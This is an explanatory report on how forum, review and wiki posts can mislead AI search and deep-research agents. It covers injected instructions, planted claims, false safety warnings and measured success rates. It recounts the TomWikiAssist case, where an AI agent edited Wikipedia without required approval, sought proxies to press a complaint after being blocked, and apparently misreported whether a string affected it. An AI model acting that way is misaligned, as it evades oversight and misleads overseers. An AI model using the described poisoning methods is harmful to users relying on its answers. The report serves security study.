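# User-generated content platforms as a delivery channel for attacks on AI agents

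## How AI agents come to read what strangers post

A user-generated content (UGC) platform is a website whose users write most of its pages. Examples include forums such as Reddit, review sites, wikis such as Wikipedia, and code hosts such as GitHub, where programmers publish software and report faults in it. Posting usually requires only a free account. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that pursues a task over several steps by searching, reading and using tools. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), an agent also keeps track of its earlier steps and can change things outside the conversation, for example by running code or making a payment.

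Agents routinely read UGC platforms because people there discuss much of what users ask about, such as which router to buy, how to cancel a subscription, or why a program keeps crashing. An agent may therefore base part of its answer on a stranger's comment. Attackers try to mislead agents this way on purpose, but a comment can also mislead them without anyone intending harm. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recall in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026).

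### One request, step by step

A user might ask an agent which antivirus program to buy for an old laptop. The model could answer from its training alone, but products and prices change. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches before answering certain kinds of questions, including those about products that might have changed.

The simplest method is to send the user's own words straight to a search engine, as in a mode Microsoft documents for quick lookups. In Microsoft's "agentic" mode, the model reads the first results and then either searches again or stops. For the antivirus question, it might look for reviews, then for complaints about a program the reviews praised, then for the current price. Anthropic's figures are one to three searches for a question about a single fact and ten or more for a comparison of several things. A deep-research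 agent goes further, running many searches and writing a report with citations. STORM, an open-source deep-research agent, researches each question from three perspectives over three turns, and Zhang and colleagues counted about 28 different web addresses per question in its results. The wording of the searches varies from run to run, so an outsider cannot predict exactly what the agent will look up.

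The search engine returns a list of pages, each with a snippet of around 25 words. Some agents read only the snippets, while others open the pages. OpenAI's web search tool for developers has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a similar routine, in which Claude searches, picks the most promising results and retrieves their full text.

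On Reddit, it matters whether an agent reads the snippet or the full thread. The three open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues tested request pages in a simple way that Reddit blocks, so by default they see only the snippet. A full thread typically runs to between 2,000 and 19,000 characters, and an agent reads each comment alongside everything else in it, but one sentence in a snippet may be half of what the agent learns from the page.

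An agent adds whatever it retrieves to its context window, the single sequence of text the model works from at any moment. Strangers' posts therefore sit in the same text as the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the model's earlier steps. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI limits the window to 128,000 tokens for web search. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so a window of that size has room for about fifty pages.

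Many agents filter the material before reading it. Recent Claude models can write and run a short program that filters the results before they enter the context window. OmniThink, another of the open-source agents, cuts pages into chunks of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match the section it is writing. These filters select for relevance, so a false comment about antivirus software can still get through when the question is about antivirus software.

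The model then writes its recommendation, usually with links to sources. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model often consults more pages than it cites, so a forum comment can affect the answer without appearing among the links. If the agent also has a browser and the user's logins, it may then buy the program.

OpenAI and Anthropic let operators, the businesses that deploy an agent in a service, block the agent from particular domains. A code sample in OpenAI's documentation blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia for a question about a diabetes drug. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping user-generated content from the search results stopped their attack but made the resulting reports worse.

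### Instructions and data in the same window

SQL injection is an earlier version of this problem. Many websites send the text visitors enter in a form to a database, and for years attackers used those forms to enter commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever a visitor typed as data and never as a command.

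Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers do label the parts of the context window, and they train models to prioritise the user's request over anything in a web page that looks like an instruction. Both measures make a model less likely to obey a sentence in a forum comment. Neither rules it out the way a parameterised query stops input from being run as a command, because the model has only learned a tendency, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that overcomes it.

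Exploiting this weakness has been called prompt injection since 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing into the chat, who might get a customer-service bot to reveal its confidential instructions or break its operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation but places text in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The victim is then the user, who has only asked the agent to do its job. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it.

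Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They tested their attacks on applications they had built themselves and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat could sit in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected its behaviour even when a human visitor could not see them. They listed social media posts among the places from which a search might retrieve an attacker's text. Current agents can do far more on a user's behalf than the tools of early 2023 could, but an attacker's text still reaches the model in the same way.

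Newer models mostly resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) notes that an early attack could be as simple as adding instructions to a Wikipedia article, which models would often follow without question. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, reported by The Decoder, no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% on direct attacks. The rate was higher for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as a forum post would.

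Attackers have also adapted, and their most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which uses a plausible story to deceive people. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, an email posing as routine office business, that succeeded half the time in testing.

Few people who work on the problem expect the remaining gap to close completely. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The browser company Brave took a similar view in June 2026 in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, which argues that any system is exposed if it puts trusted instructions and outside content into a shared context window, whether the model runs in a data centre or on the user's computer.

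*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) presents the most developed version of this argument. It gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but the same email is an attack if the approval is false. A rule strict enough to stop every false approval will also block real ones.

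The evidence comes from a test of two prompt injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority that the user had never granted. The detectors did about as well as chance, scoring between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance level. The test was hard by design, since the detectors saw only the email and not what the user had authorised. The wider argument is informal and applies to agents that cannot check a claim. An agent that could ask the head of department, for example, would be in a better position.

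An agent looking for antivirus software might find a forum comment saying that a certain program runs well on old laptops. The comment gives no order, so a model that ignores every instruction on the web would still read it as information. If the comment is honest, it is what the agent went to the forum to find.

### Posting on someone else's page

An attacker could put the same text on their own website, but getting an agent to read it there is difficult. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to promote such sites through search engine optimisation, which means trying to raise a page's position in search results. This is slow and uncertain, and Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of more than $80 billion a year for what companies spend on it.

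On the open web, sellers also have to get their product pages in front of an agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, study a seller who can write only the text attached to its own product, and find that this text can steer an agent's recommendation and the choices of simulated users. Their test skips the step of reaching the agent, because the product starts as one of three candidates the agent already has.

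An attacker who comments on a popular thread doesn't need to get a new page to rank in search results. The thread already ranks well because people have read it and linked to it for years, and the new comment is retrieved with the rest of it. The attacker also benefits from the platform's reputation. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a question about Mexican restaurants near Austin. They intercepted the search results on their way to an agent called Co-STORM and added one sentence praising a restaurant they had made up to the snippet from a Reddit forum about food in Austin. They posted nothing on the live web. The agent's report recommended the invented restaurant alongside real ones and cited the Reddit thread as its source. A user who checked the link would have seen the address of a genuine local forum, which looks much more trustworthy than a newly registered website.

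The page also has human readers, who can help or hurt the attacker. Some may believe the comment and repeat it, but the regulars of an Austin food forum are the people most likely to notice that a restaurant does not exist. The attacker also has less control than a website owner, who can hide text from human visitors, as Brave did on the page it built for a test, or send agents a different page. A comment box usually strips out the formatting that would hide text, so the agent and the regulars see the same words.

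How much a stranger can change depends on the platform. On append-only platforms, such as forum comments, product reviews and issue reports on code hosts, users can add text below or beside what others have written but cannot alter it, though they can often edit or delete their own posts. An attacker's text there always appears alongside other people's, and a comment far down a long thread may fall outside the part that the agent keeps.

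An open-edit platform, such as Wikipedia, lets users rewrite the page itself. A false sentence in a Wikipedia article has no username beside it, so it appears to come from the encyclopaedia. It is also easier to undo, because the software stores every earlier version and any other editor can restore one. Some sites combine individual posts with open editing. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users can propose changes to other people's answers, and experienced members review the proposals of newer ones.

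### Who moderates these platforms

Moderation is the work of deciding which posts stay up, and most large platforms divide it between software, employees and volunteers. Automated filters come first because only they can check every post. They look for known spam links, bursts of posting from new accounts and text that resembles earlier abuse, then block a post or hold it for human review. Paid staff, many of whom work for outside contractors, handle user reports and serious breaches of the platform's rules. Facebook and YouTube rely mainly on filters and paid staff. Reddit has both, but volunteers run its individual forums (subreddits), write the local rules and remove most of what breaks them, often with a tool that deletes posts matching patterns they have chosen. On Wikipedia, volunteers do nearly all the moderation, helped by programs that reverse obvious vandalism within minutes. On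 code hosts, the people who maintain a project usually moderate its issue reports themselves. Much moderation happens only after a reader complains or a volunteer notices a post, and an agent may well read it before then. An agent can also go on reading a comment for some time after a moderator has deleted it, because Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, stores copies of pages and may return an older version.

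## What counts as a post aimed at an agent

An agent-targeted payload is the part of a post that its author wrote to change what an agent says or does. In the Austin test, the payload was the one sentence praising the invented restaurant, and the rest of the snippet was ordinary forum text. The definition depends on the author's purpose, so it excludes text that misleads an agent by accident but can include text that every agent ignores. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which sorts indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions, likewise labels the change an injection's author wanted, whether or not the agent makes it.

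However, an author's purpose isn't visible on the page, so researchers who search for payloads have to go by the wording. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and then reviewed the matches. They kept a match if the text functioned as an instruction to an automated model, and dropped it if the text only described, quoted or explained one. That test is sensible for orders, but it would miss the sentence about the restaurant, which doesn't contain one.

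### Orders, concealment and harm

Giving an order, hiding it and meaning harm are separate features of a prompt injection, and many payloads have only one or two of them. People often picture an injection with all three, like the job applicant's hidden line in a CV.

Not every hidden instruction is an attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) mentions that some teachers put odd instructions in white text in their assignments to catch students who paste the assignment into a language model. Other hidden instructions are jokes. Google's threat researchers searched an archive of the public web and found an invisible instruction telling AI assistants to change their tone, and SecurityWeek describes a prank of this type that has the assistant tweet like a bird.

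Harmful orders can also be in plain view, as in the early attacks that added instructions to Wikipedia articles. A forum user who openly asks AI tools to leave a post alone is also giving an order, but means no harm. Hidden text can do damage without containing an order. In December 2024, The Guardian found that invisible praise on a web page could outweigh bad reviews in the answers of ChatGPT's search tool, according to Wikipedia's article *Prompt injection*. A fake review on a shopping site can cost the user money even though it is neither hidden nor an order.

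Whether text counts as hidden depends on who is reading it and how. Khodayari and colleagues opened pages in a Chrome browser and classed text as hidden if, for example, its letters were no more than one pixel high or its contrast with the background was below a set ratio. By that standard, some pale grey text would count as hidden even though people can read it with a little effort. A blind student's screen reader may also read a teacher's white text aloud. The question comes up less often on UGC platforms because few comment boxes allow hidden text.

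Harm is harder to judge, and researchers disagree about it even for similar text. Google found a page that lures agents to an address where text streams forever, and classified it as deterring AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues classified instructions meant to flood an agent with useless text as offensive. A site owner tired of scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) could have written either one. Khodayari and colleagues could not tell what the writer wanted, beyond overriding the agent's task, for about one in six of the instructions they confirmed.

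### Planted claims

An injected instruction tells the agent what to do. A planted claim states something false or promotional for the agent to repeat or act on, without giving it an order.

An injected instruction has to pull the agent away from what the user asked. A forum comment telling a shopping agent to forget the laptop and send an email is out of place whoever wrote it, and developers can train a model to ignore such instructions. A planted claim instead works through the user's request, as the forum comment about antivirus software for old laptops would. Such a comment can look normal even if the program doesn't do what the comment says or the person praising it works for the company. Someone would have to test the program or find out who posted the comment to discover this. Zhang and colleagues tried lightweight anomaly detection, which looks for text that stands out from its surroundings,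 but it did not reliably find the sentences they had added.

Not everyone would call a planted claim prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote about an attack that got a coding agent to start malware. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed an instruction from the website involved, and Willison (2026) agreed in August that this was not a classic prompt injection. By the same standard, an agent that believes a fake review has been deceived, much as a person might be, rather than prompt-injected.

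This is also why planted claims shade into ordinary marketing. A bakery owner might answer a question on a local forum, under the bakery's name, by truthfully saying that the shop opens at six and bakes its own rye bread. If the owner hopes AI agents will pick this up, the post is a planted claim under the definition, though it is harmless and most readers would welcome it. An owner who posts the same thing while posing as a customer is deceiving people, and one who invents a case of food poisoning at the bakery across the road has gone much further. All three posts could appear in the same thread and look equally normal.

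Businesses wrote fake reviews long before agents read them, and the same fake review can influence both people and agents. It contains a planted claim only if its author meant to influence agents; otherwise it is a fake review that an agent happened to read. Outsiders usually can't tell what the author intended, so counts of planted claims on real platforms will always be less certain than counts of injected instructions. Experiments don't have this problem, because the researchers write the posts themselves.

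### False safety warnings

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, ran the most direct comparison between claims and orders. They assembled pages of reviews for ten kinds of travel service, including diving centres, taxi drivers and small wineries, and planted reviews recommending a fictitious company. A quarter of the reviews on each page were planted. In the main version, these reviews reported an invented danger at competing businesses. None of them addressed an AI model or told it to do anything.

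The researchers then gave a model a page and a traveller's question, and counted how often it named the made-up company as its main or only recommendation. The model did so for 60.4% of questions when the page contained false safety warnings, nearly as often as when it contained orders to the model in the same positions (66.0%). With no planted reviews, the rate was 0.7%.

The models usually reached that result by rejecting the competitors as unsafe. Developers train models to steer users away from danger, and here that caution helped the attacker, which explains the paper's title. Accusing the competitors of unethical conduct had little effect (8.2%), about the same as only praising the made-up company (6.8%).

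Fake reviews that compared the businesses on particular qualities, as a keen customer might, also worked. On four of the six models, they worked better than false safety warnings. The most resistant model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, was instead more susceptible to the warnings, choosing the made-up company 22.5% of the time after a safety warning and 9.3% of the time after a detailed comparison. The other models often chose the made-up company after a persuasive comparison alone.

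Detectors built to catch injected instructions missed most of the false warnings. ProtectAI's detector let through all of the warnings and 54% of the orders, and Lakera Guard let through 78% of the warnings and 16% of the orders. Lakera Guard also flagged 8% of the genuine reviews, so making it strict enough to catch every false warning would probably make it flag many more genuine reviews.

In most of these tests, the model was given the page and didn't have to search for it. When Zendel and colleagues added a search step for two of the services, the attacks succeeded between 1% and 57% of the time, depending mainly on how often the search returned a page with planted reviews. The six models were not among the strongest available by November 2026. Although the tests used a large share of planted reviews, four on a page of 120 worked almost as well as 32.

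The researchers also put a page online and asked four commercial browser agents to read it, 20 times for each type of attack. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot chose the made-up company every time after the false warnings and 20% of the time after the orders. After the warnings, Perplexity's Comet chose it 60% of the time and OpenAI's Codex browser 20% of the time, but neither chose it after the orders. Brave's assistant chose it every time in both cases. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the difference for Edge and Comet is large.

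In one test, the developer instructed the model to find independent support for a safety claim before rejecting a business because of it. Across the three models and three services used, this cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the reported danger in nearly every answer, but they rarely acted on it. However, the first honest customer to report a real danger has no independent support either. Zendel and colleagues did not measure how many true warnings the instruction would delay, or how well it would work against attackers who knew about it.

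### Jokes, tutorials and notices to bots

The glue-on-pizza answer is easy to classify once the author's purpose is clear. The Reddit user whom 404 Media identified as the source posted the joke long before AI search summaries existed. Google's May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* attributed such answers to sarcastic or "troll-y" forum content that its system had treated as advice. Another bad answer came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Neither text contains a payload, because their authors weren't writing for an AI. The same joke posted a few months before the summaries appeared might have been aimed at an AI, because some Reddit users were by then discussing how to feed AI systems fake posts, as the Daily Dot reported.

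The system later repeated the glue advice, this time citing a news article about the original mistake, even though the journalist had mentioned the advice to mock it. Fortune (2024) called this a "self-fulfilling feedback loop".

Security tutorials create a similar problem. A tutorial may quote an injected instruction in full, but its author wants to teach people, not redirect an agent. About half of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues first collected were false, with tutorials, documentation and news stories among the usual causes. Google's researchers also found that most of their raw matches were harmless. A tutorial is not a payload, but an agent that reads one could still mistake the quotation for an order. Developers testing an agent therefore have reason to include tutorials, even though moderators have no reason to remove them.

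Notices telling scrapers to keep away are payloads, since they are meant to change what an automated reader does. Website owners traditionally do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not open. Someone with a profile on a large platform can't edit that file, so the nearest substitute is a line in the profile or post. Most such notices are injected instructions with a protective purpose, but some rely on a claim instead. SecurityWeek mentions site owners who try to deter assistants by describing the content as dangerous and sensitive. If the content is ordinary, the description is a false planted claim with a protective purpose.

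Some forums, sign-up pages and job application forms contain a challenge that asks any AI reading it to include a particular word or detail in its reply. A person would normally skip it, so a reply that contains the detail suggests a bot. A less common version tells the agent to contact an outside address, which reveals the agent to whoever monitors that address. These challenges are also injected instructions, and they can affect people who have done nothing wrong, such as a disabled applicant who uses an agent to fill in a long form.

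### The TomWikiAssist case

In March 2026 a Wikipedia editor used protective text of this kind against an agent that was editing the encyclopaedia under the account name TomWikiAssist. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model work without step-by-step supervision. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. 404 Media broke the story in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Jacobs told the outlet that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it.

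The agent wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. The fullest account of what happened next, The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, reports that volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of a language model and raised the matter on 6 March. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page saying so. Wikipedia requires bots to get approval before they edit. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that TomWikiAssist later admitted it had not applied because the process was slow.

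An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude. The agent stopped replying, and another editor blocked its account.

A blocked user can normally still write on their own talk page, where other editors leave messages. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account used that page to ask what the agent was for. The agent gave a long answer the next day and named its operator. When an editor posted the string again, the agent carried on and wrote a complaint accusing the editor of using a slur ("clanker") and calling the string "targeted interference" with its part in the discussion. The block kept it from filing the complaint through the proper channel, so it asked other editors to file it. An administrator then took away its access to the talk page.

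In *The Interrogation*, a 12 March post on its own blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) described the block as fair but objected to the editors' questions about who ran it. It called the string "a prompt injection technique" and said the string had not affected its responses. The post did not mention the complaint.

There is good reason to think the string may have had an effect at least once. The agent's silence after the first attempt is weak evidence, since the block came soon afterwards. But The Wikipedian reports that the editor named in the complaint checked the project's public code history and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If the first attempt worked, that change would explain why the second did not.

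The blog post may not have been the agent's own idea either. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the string. In an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was surprised by how upset some people were. Later that month, Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-written text, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

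### Whether a defender's text is different

The agent's description of the string was mostly right. The editor could not change the agent's instructions, so, like an attacker, the editor put text where the agent would read it, hoping to override what its operator wanted. The string was unusual because it gave no order in words and relied on a safety feature built into the model. But its only purpose was to make the agent stop, so it belongs with injected instructions rather than planted claims.

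There are strong reasons, based on who was entitled to do what, to judge the editor less harshly than an attacker, and most people probably would. Wikipedia's volunteers run the site, and the agent was breaking one of their rules. The string would only have made the agent stop, while an attacker would have wanted it to work for someone else.

However, they don't change how the text works. A block applies to one account, but a string on a public page can affect any agent that reads the page and runs on the same model, including one that a student has asked to summarise the dispute. As with the refund email, the agent can't reliably check whether the writer had the authority. If it stopped for anyone who sounded like a moderator, it would also stop for impostors, and a model trained to ignore strangers' orders learns to ignore the well-meant ones too. The defender's text therefore works the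 same way as the attacker's and differs only in its purpose, which needs a separate label.

### A working classification

The first question in classifying a post is whether its author was trying to influence an agent. If so, the payload is an injected instruction, a planted claim, or both. The author's aim is a separate label, and "unclear" is better than a guess when the evidence doesn't settle it. Whether the payload is visible is also a separate label, because a website owner who controls the formatting could hide any of the payloads below.

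| Type | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Hostile | An order added to a Wikipedia article to divert agents from the user's task |
| Injected instruction | Protective | A notice telling scrapers to keep away; a challenge that exposes bots; the string posted to stop TomWikiAssist |
| Injected instruction | Playful | A request that AI assistants tweet like a bird |
| Planted claim | Deceptive | A false safety warning about a competitor; praise for a restaurant that does not exist |
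| Planted claim | Honest promotion | A bakery's accurate post about itself, written partly for agents |
| Planted claim | Protective | A false statement that ordinary content is dangerous, meant to deter scrapers |
| No payload | None towards agents | The glue joke; a tutorial that quotes an injection; a customer's sincere review, even if mistaken |

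## Why one post can reach many agents

Two people who want to cancel the same internet service will rarely phrase the question the same way, so their agents will run different searches. Both agents may still read the same Reddit thread, because it matches most ways of asking about the subject. Anyone who comments on that thread can reach both users, and many others, without knowing what any of them asked.

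### The same pages for different questions

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how often this happens. They chose 230 questions on subjects where people tend to consult forums and bad advice could do harm. They had a language model rephrase each question ten times, then drew 11 topics at random from the results, with 176 questions in total. The topics included cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and antivirus software. Three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) searched Google through the same commercial service and wrote reports answering the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

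Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight large UGC platforms, and more than half of those came from Reddit. The total UGC share is probably higher, because the agents also cited smaller forums, such as Xfinity's, that are not among the eight. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that UGC made up 23% of the pages in Chinese-language searches for product recommendations, and 52% of the pages ranked first.

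A large share of UGC would be of limited use to an attacker if every question led to different pages. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves the same page. For an agent *A*, a page *u* and a set of questions *Q*, the formula is:

$$\text{recurrence}(u)=\frac{|\{q\in Q : u\in R_A(q)\}|}{|Q|}$$

Here *R<sub>A</sub>(q)* is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question *q*. The top of the fraction is the number of questions for which that set includes page *u*, and the bottom, |*Q*|, is the number of questions in all. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing a Roomba i3 with a Dyson V15, which gives the video a recurrence of 11/11, or 1. (The agents read the text around a video, such as its title and description, and not the video itself.)

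Most recurring pages had a far lower recurrence score. The researchers called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on a topic, so a page retrieved for two of the 33 Xfinity questions would qualify with a recurrence of only 0.06. By that loose standard, STORM had 163 recurring UGC pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. Nearly every topic had at least one, but the numbers varied widely. STORM found 48 on cancelling Xfinity and only one on supplements for weight loss. The researchers suspect that health authorities' websites fill the results for the supplements topic.

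Different agents also found some of the same pages. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring UGC pages in common, so a single comment on one of them could reach users of both agents. Both agents used the same search service, so the overlap might be smaller between agents that use different search engines.

Recurrence measures only how widely a page could spread a comment. Even if an agent retrieves the page for every question on a topic, it may cut off the part with the comment, or read the comment and leave it out of its report.

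### From retrieval to recommendation

To find out what agents do with such a comment, Zhang and colleagues picked the UGC page that each agent had retrieved most often on each topic. They then reran the questions and altered the search results before the agent saw them. The Austin restaurant test was part of this experiment. Whenever the chosen page came up, they added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to its snippet. Otherwise, they left the results unchanged.

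No agent named an invented product without first retrieving the altered page. The chance that a report names the product is therefore the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance of a mention once exposure has happened:

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention given exposure})$$

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the invented product in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs.

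| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Of those, runs that named the product | All runs that named the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is closest to what a user would experience, with between 22% and 37% of all reports naming something that doesn't exist. The middle column shows how often an agent repeated the text once it had retrieved it, which ranged from 38% to 51%. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it but named the product only about half the time, so a citation doesn't mean that the agent passed on the false claim.

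These rates could be too high or too low for a real attack. The researchers chose each page from records of the agents' own searches, which someone watching only a search engine would not have. But they always put the added text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the share of all reports naming the product to between 33% and 46%.

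The second and third columns are easy to confuse, and the paper's abstract mixes them up. It says agents cited the attacker's text in 38–51% of the generated reports, but in the results that range is the share of *exposed* reports that *named* the product. The abstract also attributes rates of 30–53% to an attack on an entire subreddit, but the matching figures in the results come from altering three pages per topic and again count only exposed reports.

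404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which covered an early draft, added to the confusion by reporting that agents cite user-generated content "in roughly half of all queries". Readers could easily mistake that figure for the attack's success rate. Hal Triedman, one of the three researchers, gave a better summary in a July 2026 interview with the investigations outlet Indicator. He put the success rate at between 20% and 40%, which fits the rate for all reports.

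### Topics, full pages and supplements

The rates behind these averages varied widely by topic. Once exposed, STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance company every time but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. Co-STORM named the company in 67% of exposed reports and the cryptocurrency in 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious about an unknown cryptocurrency than about an unknown towing service. For antivirus software, the rates ranged from 20% for OmniThink to 60% for STORM. Many of these percentages are rough because they are based on 11 questions or fewer.

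The researchers also tested whether a longer page would weaken the effect of the added text. They gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of promotion at the end of three threads per topic. The promotion made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Among reports exposed to the promotion, 53% of Co-STORM's named the product, compared with 41% of STORM's and 30% of OmniThink's.

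The paper compares these figures with the snippet test on a single page, which makes the effect of a full thread look small. The snippet test on three pages is a fairer comparison, and its rates were 62%, 52% and 42%. Reading the whole thread therefore lowered the rate by about ten percentage points for each agent, even though the added text was ten times longer. Across all reports, including those without exposure, the full-thread rates were between 18% and 31%.

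A later experiment used 460 questions about medical supplements, most of them about substances that US regulators have not approved. The researchers ran it after moderators of supplement forums complained of attempts to manipulate AI answers. They took the questions from Reddit posts by people deciding what to take, and had a language model reword them. Co-STORM retrieved altered text for 99 of the questions, and in 46 reports, or 10%, it named a compound that does not exist.

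That is a third of Co-STORM's rate in the main test, mainly because exposure fell from 60.6% to 21.5%. The supplement questions were much more varied than 11 rewordings of one question, so they led back to the same text less often. Once exposed, Co-STORM named the false compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test. One in ten is still a high rate for advice about what to swallow or inject. However, even the 21.5% exposure figure may be too high, because questions that began as Reddit posts may be unusually likely to lead a search back to Reddit.

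### What commercial agents cite

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. Both products search from their companies' own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results, and the researchers considered it unethical to put false text on the live web. Instead, they only asked both products the same 176 questions and examined the citations.

Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to UGC, compared with 3 of 748 (0.4%) for OpenAI's agent. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 different questions. Citations show only part of what an agent reads, so neither percentage measures how often an agent is exposed to UGC. Gemini's citations do show that the same few pages recur in a commercial product, but OpenAI's show little sign of this.

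Research on political questions also supports this. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the sources that AI search tools cite by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. The easiest category is somewhat wider than UGC, because it includes blogs and other self-run sites as well as platforms that require only registration. When asked about party policies in September 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash took 31% of its citations from this category for American parties and 20% for Japanese ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 took 7% of its citations from it for Japanese parties.

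Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) repeated the exercise in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, using answers from May 2026. Easily modified sources made up 13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations for the United States and 17% for Japan. For GPT-5, the share had fallen to 0.1% or less in both countries. The questions and the Gemini version had changed since the first study, so the comparison can't show how much the products improved.

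Political questions are also easier than most to answer without user-generated content, because parties publish their own policies. GPT-5 took 67% of its American citations and 83% of its Japanese ones from the website of the party in question. A question such as where to have brunch in Detroit has no official source. Zhang and colleagues mention an industry analysis of more than four billion citations, which found that Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. OpenAI's low figures for a deep-research product and for political questions may therefore not hold for everything people ask ChatGPT.

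Mochizuki and Noguchi also gave the tools descriptions of users with different political views and levels of knowledge, and the mix of sources barely changed. The study looked at types of publisher, not individual pages, but it gives no reason to expect that personalisation would steer users towards different kinds of source.

None of these studies measured how long a planted comment would survive. The comment has to stay up until a search engine indexes it, which can take time, and the page then has to keep its place in the results until a user asks. The Cornell Tech experiment skipped both steps by adding the text at the moment of the search, so its results describe what happens if a comment lasts. The formula does not yet include a factor for the chance that a real comment would last.

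### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and later models might be less likely to follow a stranger's recommendation. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models. Each either placed false text directly in the results or counted only the cases where the agent had seen it, so their figures are comparable to those in the middle column of the table.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like ordinary use in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They built a closed collection of about 72,000 real web pages and added 770 pages promoting invented brands, an average of five per brand. Ten agents could search the collection, open pages and search again before recommending a product. In the simplest version, the false pages were typically personal or community posts that made unsupported claims. After seeing at least one such page, Claude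 Opus 4.8 endorsed the invented brand in 30% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33%. When the false pages looked more official, with ratings and certificates, the rates rose to 52% and 47%.

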